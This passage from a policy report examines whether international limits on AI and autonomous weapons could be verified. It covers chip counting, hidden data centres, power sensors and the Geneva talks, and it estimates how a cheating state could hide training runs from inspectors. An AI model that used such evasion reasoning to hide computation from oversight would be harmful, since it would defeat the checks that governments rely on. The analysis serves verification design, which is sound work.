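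The ban seems to have influenced the United States even though the country never joined. Abramson notes that it had made no new mines, had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had transferred banned mines to no one until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that allows much wider use, ending decades of restraint. Russia, by contrast, has used mines heavily throughout the war in Ukraine. A treaty on AI or autonomous weapons without the leading military powers could have similarly uneven results.

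### How far the four cases reach

The table lists the features that matter most for AI.

| Case | Dual-use? | Inspected? | Breach detected? | Harm to compliant states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | Partly | Yes, until 1927 | Mostly, within a few years | Limited in the 1920s, greater once Germany rearmed without a response |
| Naval treaties | Very little | No | Overweight ships often missed, but Japan announced its exit | Disputed, mostly from slow rearmament |
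| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No | After almost 18 years | No known military loss, but a hidden danger to Europe and China |
| Mine Ban Treaty | No | No, members report on themselves | Russia had no promise to break, and Ukraine announced its suspension | A gap of some years without mines for states near Russia |

These four cases can disprove claims about all treaties. The Soviet programme shows that large-scale secret cheating doesn't always give the cheater a usable military lead, and Versailles shows that thorough inspection isn't enough to make a treaty work. But the cases can't establish how often cheating helps the cheater, because they aren't a random sample. They resemble AI in particular ways, and three are famous partly because something went wrong. A different selection might include the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States and Russia destroyed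 their declared stocks while inspectors watched.

In each case, the treaty's effects are also hard to separate from other causes. For instance, the Depression affected what democracies spent on warships in the 1930s, and the Soviet collapse cut short a biological weapons programme that might have become more dangerous with another ten years.

Late detection is more dangerous with AI than with the other four technologies, because a hidden AI model could help its owner build a better one, while a secret stock of anthrax can't help design new weapons. A cheater's lead in AI might therefore grow faster the longer it went unnoticed, and a delay in detection that did little damage in the 1980s could decide the outcome.

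## Whether breaches of an AI agreement could be detected in time

Inspectors with full access to a large data centre could probably catch a forbidden training run there. They would find it much harder to discover an undeclared site, and harder still to check how an army uses its software. Whether they would detect a breach in time depends on where the agreement sets its limit and how long a cheater needs to benefit from breaking it.

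### What inspectors would have to establish

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts, divide the job of checking rules like this into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that:

1. each declared run happened as its owner described it;
2. the declared runs obey the rules;
3. known data centres did no large undeclared work;
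4. nobody has hidden enough chips to break the rules elsewhere.

A cheater will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation at a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheater will use a hidden one and face a 30% risk of being caught.

How much computing a cheater has to hide depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips. Two would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. The table shows how long a run of each size would take on H100 chips at full speed.

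| Number of H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Real runs are slower. In their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume that chips work at half speed, which would double these times. The lower limit is still much harder to check, because a few hundred chips could break it within months, whereas breaking the higher limit within a year would take tens of thousands.

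### The methods and their readiness

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimate how long various verification methods would take to prepare. Scher also helped write the draft treaty. The table combines the paper's estimates with the judgments of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | How intrusive | Readiness |
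|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Undeclared chips, and what declared chips compute | Very: inspectors and cameras inside data centres | Under 1 year |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chips without the feature, or with a stolen key | Slightly | 2 to 4 years |
| Satellites | Large buildings and cooling equipment | Small sites, and whether a site is used for AI | Slightly: no consent needed | Under 1 year |
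| Re-running declared work | Whether a run happened as described | Work that nobody declared | Very: needs code and data | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Chips outside the tapped network | Very, unless the device keeps the data sealed | Needs research |
| Power sensors | Patterns in electricity use | Small runs, and some disguised ones | Moderately | Needs research |
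| Limits on data links | Whether groups of chips can train together | Runs small enough for one group | Moderately: no code needed | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Security features in chips | Almost anything a chip runs | Older, insecure chips | Little physical access, but very sensitive data | At least 2 years |
| Insiders and intelligence | Anything that somebody knows or records | Small, loyal teams | Varies | Available now |

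Both reports are mostly theoretical. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research before they can be used, but they think giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a government that doesn't want to wait for tamper-proof chips can station inspectors where ordinary chips are used.

### Counting chips

Under a registry, owners declare how many AI chips they have and where they are. Inspectors visit and check the identifying numbers on a random sample. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has moved only 100, the chance falls to about 26%. Those 100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months.

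*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Cameras and guarded exits could cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set these up in under two years because data centres already have cameras and fences.

Remote checks of a chip's location would need fewer visits. Servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second can't have come from more than about 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If someone extracts that key, another device can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable government.

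The US Congress is considering a version of this idea for export controls. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and senators have added a companion version to their annual defence bill. The law would give governments some experience with location tracking, but it wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself.

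New chips are the easiest to count. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, think that such tracking would be technically sufficient today and that states could halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

Chips already in circulation are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of that million are probably in ordinary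 commercial use, but 1% of them, about 10,000 chips, could break the draft treaty's limit in little more than a day if they were in one place and about as fast as an H100.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the world's frontier chips. Epoch looked only for the largest facilities and used public sources, so governments could find a much larger share by using subpoenas and spies.

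### Looking for hidden sites

If inspectors can't account for every chip, they have to look for the data centres that house them. Large data centres give off so much heat that they need distinctive cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every site in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

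Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten say intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. That makes them harder to recognise and leaves far more buildings to check. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in electricity records, but factories, cryptocurrency miners and large hospitals can produce one too.

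The test also involved sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively concealing its work, other states can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. They consider detecting hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get stricter.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view earlier and recommend tracking chips more than buildings. They add that better methods for training one model across several sites will make individual sites smaller. If every new chip is tracked, though, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. After that, a hidden stock of chips can't grow and will gradually wear out.

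### Confirming what the chips computed

Inspectors who know where a chip is still have to find out what it is being used for. The draft treaty lets data centres keep running existing models for customers, but the same chips could be training a new model.

One way to check a training run is to repeat part of it. The owner keeps a sealed record of its code, data and intermediate results, and inspectors pick a stretch of the run and repeat it on other chips. If the results match, they can subtract that work from the total the data centre could have done to find how much computing is unaccounted for. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, if inspectors confirmed what 95% of the chips were doing, the other 500 could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

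Repeating the work requires a second data centre that both governments trust not to leak code or model weights, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check declared work without a processor that both sides trust. A device records the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving the data centre. The hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data changes. The owner must later show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. The paper does not cover the detection of undeclared sites.

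Power sensors need no access to code, but Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that they would work against a determined state, because a developer could disguise training if it accepted some loss of speed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) is more encouraging. It tests a method that checks a data centre's power use for signs of training, five minutes at a time. The method withstood most of the disguises tried, and those that defeated it made training slower or less effective.

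Long training runs are easier to catch because the evidence accumulates. Suppose the sensor flags 1% of five-minute periods in a data centre that isn't training anything, and 4% during a well-disguised run. A single flag is weak evidence, but a day has 288 such periods, so the sensor would produce about three flags a day when there is no training and about twelve during the disguised run. Inspectors could tell the two apart within days. This is good evidence that sensors could help at a known site, but a government with years to prepare might find disguises the researchers didn't try.

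Another option is to prevent large training runs by slowing the links between chips, which avoids having to monitor the runs. Training on many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' text questions does. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods available soon, since it takes only modest changes to existing equipment and no access to code. But it could interfere with permitted uses such as generating video, and new training methods might work over slower links. It also suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one, because a single group of 128 chips can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

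Chips could also monitor their own use. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a tamper-resistant log. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced related features, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a separate monitoring processor, locked in a box with each chip, in less than two years. They thought building equally secure features into the chips themselves might take three to five years.

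Two years later, the tools still aren't ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI for the research. The overview says that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. So at known sites, the lack of tools mainly makes an agreement more disruptive, rather than impossible to check. That disruption could still prevent an agreement, since few governments would switch off services that hospitals and businesses use every day.

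Company records could support a milder rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that AI companies log how they use their chips and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but claim that more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

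An estimate with an error of 6% would be accurate enough for a rule like that, because a company that was supposed to cut the share to 20% couldn't hide that it was still at 66%. The same estimate would be useless for enforcing the draft treaty, because if a company had 100,000 H100s, 6% of them could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

### Learning from people

Large projects need engineers, electricians, managers and guards, any of whom might disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues propose programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These need no new technology, and they could reveal hidden sites as well as violations at known ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. If fifty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same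 remote town, other governments would have reason to suspect a secret project.

How likely insiders are to report a secret breach depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 92% with 500 people, but less than 10% with 20.

The Soviet biological weapons programme went almost 18 years without a defector who could prove what it was, which suggests that even 0.5% may be far too high for a state that watches its scientists closely. Many of the staff may not have known the programme's purpose, though, and an AI company that sells products abroad would be more open. But AI research may need fewer people as models do more of the work, and a model won't defect unless someone has designed it to. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse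 to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

### Why checking gets harder over time

It is uncertain whether efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, and the true rate matters a lot to inspectors. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. The table shows when a cheater could train it in the same time with fewer chips, if the chips themselves didn't improve.

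| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |

Satellites begin to miss undeclared sites at about 10,000 chips and are probably little help at 1,000. Faster chips would shorten these times further. The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to lengthen them, but inspectors would find those restrictions harder to check than the chips, because a researcher can test an idea on a small machine and leave almost no physical trace.

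Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could forever prevent AI from reaching a given level of ability. They think verification should instead oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or the largest experiments, at considerable cost. Their aim is more modest than the decades-long halt Scher and colleagues have in mind.

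Limits on training also do little about models that already exist. An inspector can't prove that nobody has kept a copy, and a state might need very few chips to run one for a single harmful purpose. For future models, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strict enough to keep their weights from leaving a closely monitored data centre.

A state with a copy of a model can also improve it by training it further on narrower material, which usually takes much less computation than the original training. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this, but a hundred H100 chips could reach that in 12 days. Developers can also get better results without more training by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Scher and Thiergart expect substantial dangers to come from further training and from the use of finished models, and say the size of a training run is unlikely to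 remain a good measure of danger.

### Rules on military use

Counting chips would not help verify the agreement Bessent described in November, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This is because the rule covers what the software does, whatever its size, and a drone's software could be small enough to run on the drone itself.

Suppose an agreement requires human approval for each attack, so a drone that finds a target waits for an operator to press a button. A software update could remove the wait without changing the drone's appearance, weapon or radio link, which it also needs for video. An inspector who had examined the software would not know if it was changed the next day. An army could also obey the rule on paper by having one operator approve hundreds of targets an hour without checking them properly.

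Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear inspections, which depend on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors distinguished banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable measurement would reveal how an AI system might cause harm. Researchers have made some progress in working out how models reach their decisions, but not enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

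Governments could still try some partial checks:

- **Exchanges of information.** Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures in which governments tell each other about their military AI research. These can clear up misunderstandings, but they depend on each government being honest.
- **Limits on training data.** Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule could stop developers from training frontier models on weapons data. Inspectors could check this at large data centres, but the rule wouldn't cover small military models.
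- **Locked software.** In principle, armies could use secure boot in weapons as well as in data centres, so that a drone would run only a version that both sides had approved. Inspectors would then check a sample. But few armies would let an enemy approve their software updates, especially during a war.
- **Reports from soldiers.** Thousands of drone operators would know whether they still approved attacks, and some might say so. Far fewer people would know about a change in nuclear command, which is also the change that other states would most need to discover.

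The best evidence that a state had broken a rule requiring human approval of attacks might come only from a war. If drones kept choosing and attacking new targets while their radio links were jammed, it would be hard to argue that a human had approved each attack, though an army might say that an officer had approved the whole area in advance. Since the evidence would come after the harm, the rule is mostly a statement of intent. It could still be useful if both governments fear losing control of their own weapons, because each would then have a reason to follow it even when unobserved.

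### Whether layers can make up for weak methods

McBride and Thierer, like Dodge and Hochberg, argue that inspectors can't check AI the way they check missiles. Baker and colleagues reply by proposing six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and the six together would provide a great deal of redundancy.

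If three independent layers of detection each had a 50% chance of catching a cheater, together they would catch it about 88% of the time. But the layers wouldn't be fully independent, because a team loyal enough to ignore a whistleblower programme would probably also lie well in interviews. Hidden sites would also have no sensors or network taps installed. Inspectors would have to find those sites mostly through satellites, human sources and records of missing chips, so six layers might amount to only two or three.

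Baker and colleagues also describe what states could eventually build. They say states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it doesn't extend to the strict limits in the draft treaty or to most military software.

The sceptics are therefore right about small projects and rules on software, and right that no government has a complete system ready. They are wrong that AI offers nothing to inspect, because the largest projects need so many chips and so much electricity. For rules about those projects, the main disagreement is whether governments would allow the necessary access and pay for the research.

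In November, American and Chinese researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two governments could check AI commitments. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper binds neither government, but it makes it harder to argue that verification is purely an American project.

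### Detection time and breakout time

A state doesn't gain a lasting advantage as soon as it exceeds the draft treaty's limit on computation. DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much computation as the limit allows, so a state that secretly broke it by a small margin would usually end up with a model no better than ones that already exist. Although a strict limit is easier to break unnoticed, it leaves more time between the breach and the danger.

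Suppose real danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP. A state that threw out the inspectors and openly used 100,000 H100s would need at least four months to reach that threshold. Other states would know on the first day and have those months to respond.

With 10,000 hidden chips, the same run would take about three years. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the cheater could cut the total to about two years by first waiting a year for better ones. Foreign intelligence services would then have about two years to find the site, which seems achievable but far from certain. With 100,000 hidden chips, the run would take four months, so other states would need to detect the project while the cheater was still collecting chips and building the site.

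If training becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 hidden chips could reach that scale in 12 days. No proposed method for finding hidden sites is likely to work that fast. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training becomes particularly dangerous, so a state that broke the agreement could take anywhere from days to years to reach it. This uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty about any inspection method.

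Scher and Thiergart suggest a demanding standard, that verification and enforcement should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. For a project that would otherwise use 100,000 chips, this means keeping any hidden stock below roughly 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 chips or more, so states don't seem able to meet this standard today. They could come closer by finding the missing chips before the agreement took effect.

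Inspectors also need time to confirm a breach. A strange pattern of power use or an unexplained cooling plant justifies questions but doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues list steps a government could take next, from requesting an explanation to demanding more intrusive inspections, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. If the first three steps took a month each, they would use up most of the warning in the four-month case. An agreement could save time by requiring a suspected site to shut down while the dispute is resolved, though a rival might then raise false alarms to disrupt legitimate work.

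In the illustrative model of a rival that weighs the risks, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reached about 71%. Nobody yet knows whether real inspections would reach that level. They might well do so for a very large run at a known data centre but fall short for a small hidden one.

### Tests that could settle the matter

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes and having red teams try to defeat the inspection systems. In one of the small trials already run, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on chips that keep both the model and the test questions secret. The trial showed that an outsider can test a model without taking a copy of it, but Anthropic was cooperating, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the method would work against a hostile government.

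The American companies Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit training, but the audits could show how much access auditors need and whether companies can give it without leaking secrets.

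Four harder tests would tell governments much more:

- **A hidden run at a known data centre.** One team would try to conceal training among ordinary work, and another would try to find it with sensors and network taps. Repeated trials would give a detection rate, a rate of false alarms and a typical delay.
- **A search for hidden sites.** Two allied countries could take turns concealing clusters of different sizes while the other searched. If searchers usually found 10,000 chips within a few months, the case for strict limits would be much stronger. If they regularly missed 50,000, it would be weak.
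- **A count of existing chips.** Manufacturers could compare their sales records with what owners can physically show. Reducing the unexplained remainder from about a million chips to a few thousand would do more for a strict limit than any improvement in sensors.
- **A joint inspection by the United States and China.** Each could let the other's engineers check one unimportant data centre with equipment that both sides had examined. This would test whether two rivals could agree on what the instruments showed.

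The first three need no agreement with China, and the chip count would also help Washington enforce its export controls. Publishing the results would let a future cheater learn which methods work. Governments could publish the detection rates and keep the details secret, but Beijing might then have to trust Washington's account of how well its inspectors performed.

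## Whether the United States, China and Russia would in fact defect

Inspections matter only after states have accepted something to inspect, and the United States, China and Russia have no binding limit on frontier AI between them, so none of them has a record of keeping or breaking one. In talks about military AI, they have refused several texts, accepted a few, and broken none as far as the public knows. Refusing to sign shows that a state dislikes the terms, but it doesn't show, as cheating would, that the state can't be trusted to keep agreements it signs.

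### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

The largest recent test of whether the three powers would accept limits was the talks on lethal autonomous weapons held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and according to Anews, the person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and existing protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

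Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including a majority of the convention's parties, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). By the time of the conference, about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, which draws on Reuters.

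After negotiating all night, the parties to the UN talks on AI weapons gave a group of government experts until 2028 to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, rather than agreeing on a binding mandate this year. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The experts must work by consensus, so a state that prevented a binding mandate this year can also prevent them from recommending a binding instrument in 2028.

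### Who blocked what

Reports differ on who prevented a stronger result. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times blame Russia and the United States, and Khaama Press adds Israel. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, mainly blames Russia. Diplomats said the Russian delegation deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept but were reluctant to commit to a binding treaty.

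Russia's official statements fit this last account. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the solution to problems with conventional weapons lay "purely" in full compliance with existing law. The delegate complained that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, many of them invented, to push for bans. Russia also said it would accept the meeting's rules only if non-governmental observers made no accusations against states.

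The same dispute took up much of the November conference. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia objected on the opening day to the presence of observers, including the European Union, which forced the parties into informal sessions. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the parties lost several formal meetings to Russia's procedural objections.

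The American delegate took a quite different tone in September, saying the United States wanted a new mandate that built on the experts' work and praising that work for clarifying how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. But in November the United States proposed five years for negotiations that the seven countries hoped to finish in one. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told The Guardian that 15 months would be enough.

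The United States and Russia had also weakened the experts' report before the conference began. Human Rights Watch names them among the states whose demands led to the removal of references to the design and development of weapons, ethics, and whether a system is predictable and explainable. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), they also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. The final report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

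So Russia seems to have done more to disrupt the talks, but the United States also opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Israel's role is harder to establish because the reports that name it don't describe anything its delegates did. The September statements show what Russia and the United States wanted, but the evidence about the closed-door talks in November is mostly what other diplomats told reporters.

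The opponents also include both democracies and autocracies. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. McBride and Thierer argued that safety agreements would never bind illiberal nations, but several of the countries that didn't want a binding agreement in Geneva were liberal ones.

The states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, according to Anews. Russia couldn't veto a treaty made this way, but the main military powers probably wouldn't join it, and its members would face the same problem Finland did with landmines.

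### What China supports

In its public statements, China is closer to accepting binding rules than Russia or the United States. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said in October 2025 that China supports negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". At the September meeting its delegate favoured new rules for emerging military technology. In November The Guardian counted China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

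How much China would give up under a ban on autonomous weapons depends heavily on how the ban defines them. *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes a 2018 Chinese proposal that gives such a weapon five essential features: it is lethal, operates without any human control during its whole task, cannot be stopped once activated, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and learns on its own from its surroundings. Few armies would want a weapon like that. A drone that hunted for tanks without human approval would fall outside the definition if its operator could call it back. A ban on these terms would therefore require China to give up almost nothing.

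China (2022) defended its emphasis on definitions by arguing that, because the technology is dual-use, a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and be less likely to reach a result. The argument is fair as a point about negotiating, and also convenient for a country that wants to keep building autonomous weapons.

China also risked little by giving its support in November, because Russia was likely to block a binding mandate anyway. If Russia ever drops its opposition, China will have to accept or refuse a definition that covers weapons its army wants, and its choice will be much better evidence of its intentions.

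### The summits on responsible military AI

Since 2023 governments have also held three summits on responsible military use of AI. Their declarations are not binding, so a state could sign one and ignore it without breaking any law.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed the text | Endorsed the text |
| Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed the text | Declined |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Declined | Declined |

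Russia did not take part in the first summit. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) says the group of experts in Geneva is the best forum for discussing military AI. Russia can block a text it dislikes there, whereas at a summit other states can sign without it.

Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part endorsed the A Coruña declaration, according to Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026). Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Some refusals may therefore have had little to do with AI.

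According to an analysis in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Washington declined because it wanted to keep its options open on autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions and preferred to write rules within its own alliances, while China had doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use".

China's refusals to sign two unenforceable declarations are hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to sign and cheat. A government that planned to ignore its promises would have lost nothing by signing. China seems to have seen some disadvantage in signing. It may have worried that even a vague text would restrict it later, or it may not have wanted to join a process led by American allies.

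The American position changed with the president. Biden's administration endorsed two of these texts, and Trump's refused the third. A rival negotiating with the United States would have to consider what the next president might do with the agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

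This wording is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. An AI system could sort the warnings, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response. As long as a human made the final decision, both governments would be keeping their word.

No breach of the understanding is publicly known, but nobody is checking compliance. Neither government had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the understanding required little of them, just as New START required little of Russia. More encouragingly, the two leaders agreed on it while official talks on nuclear arms were stalled, which suggests that governments that agree on little else may still agree to avoid a danger neither wants.

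Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The September meeting produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House promised talks on "risks and benefits" by November but did not make clear what each side would have to tell the other.

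Experts interviewed by VOA had modest hopes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the United States and China to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

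Until the two governments set a threshold for warnings, neither can easily break the arrangement by staying silent, because they have not promised to report anything specific.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent's claim about the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is more ambitious and less well supported. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview, he says only that neither side should start "major" operations unless a human takes part.

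The first version would bar a drone from choosing on its own to destroy a single truck, while the second would let a general approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of such choices to machines for the rest of the day.

The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's version, carried by Global Times, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't connect this with armed forces or weapons. Xinhua attributes the statement to Xi alone and doesn't report that Trump agreed. Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Guardian reports that in Geneva the same week, the United States said the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, a weaker claim than that they had agreed on it.

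The leaders may well have said what Bessent reports. But without a joint text, other governments can't look up what either side promised, and inspectors, however capable, would have no agreed standard to apply.

Within two days of the meeting, the Geneva conference gave both countries a chance to start turning the principle into law, but the United States was still reluctant to commit to a binding treaty. This suggests that Washington wants to keep the principle informal. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, because a binding rule on autonomous weapons could have gone much further and applied to US allies as well.

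Current practice also shows that being "involved" might mean very little. Antena 3 reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there and, citing press investigations, that they aim to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with AI's help. If 50 officers shared that work, each would have three minutes per target. The Pentagon could call that human involvement, and so could the Chinese army if it did the same.

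### Refusals to slow down

Neither government has offered to slow frontier AI development. Trump has said he won't "stifle" it. Bessent told CNBC that the race for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military decisions. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China's refusal is less explicit. Trump said before the September summit that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and the Global Times editorial attacked Amodei's appeal for a slower pace. But Trump is an American describing China's position, and the editorial is a newspaper's opinion. China's conduct is clearer. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. A country that expected to keep competing and didn't want Washington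 to control its progress would do this, especially after the chip rule of 16 November.

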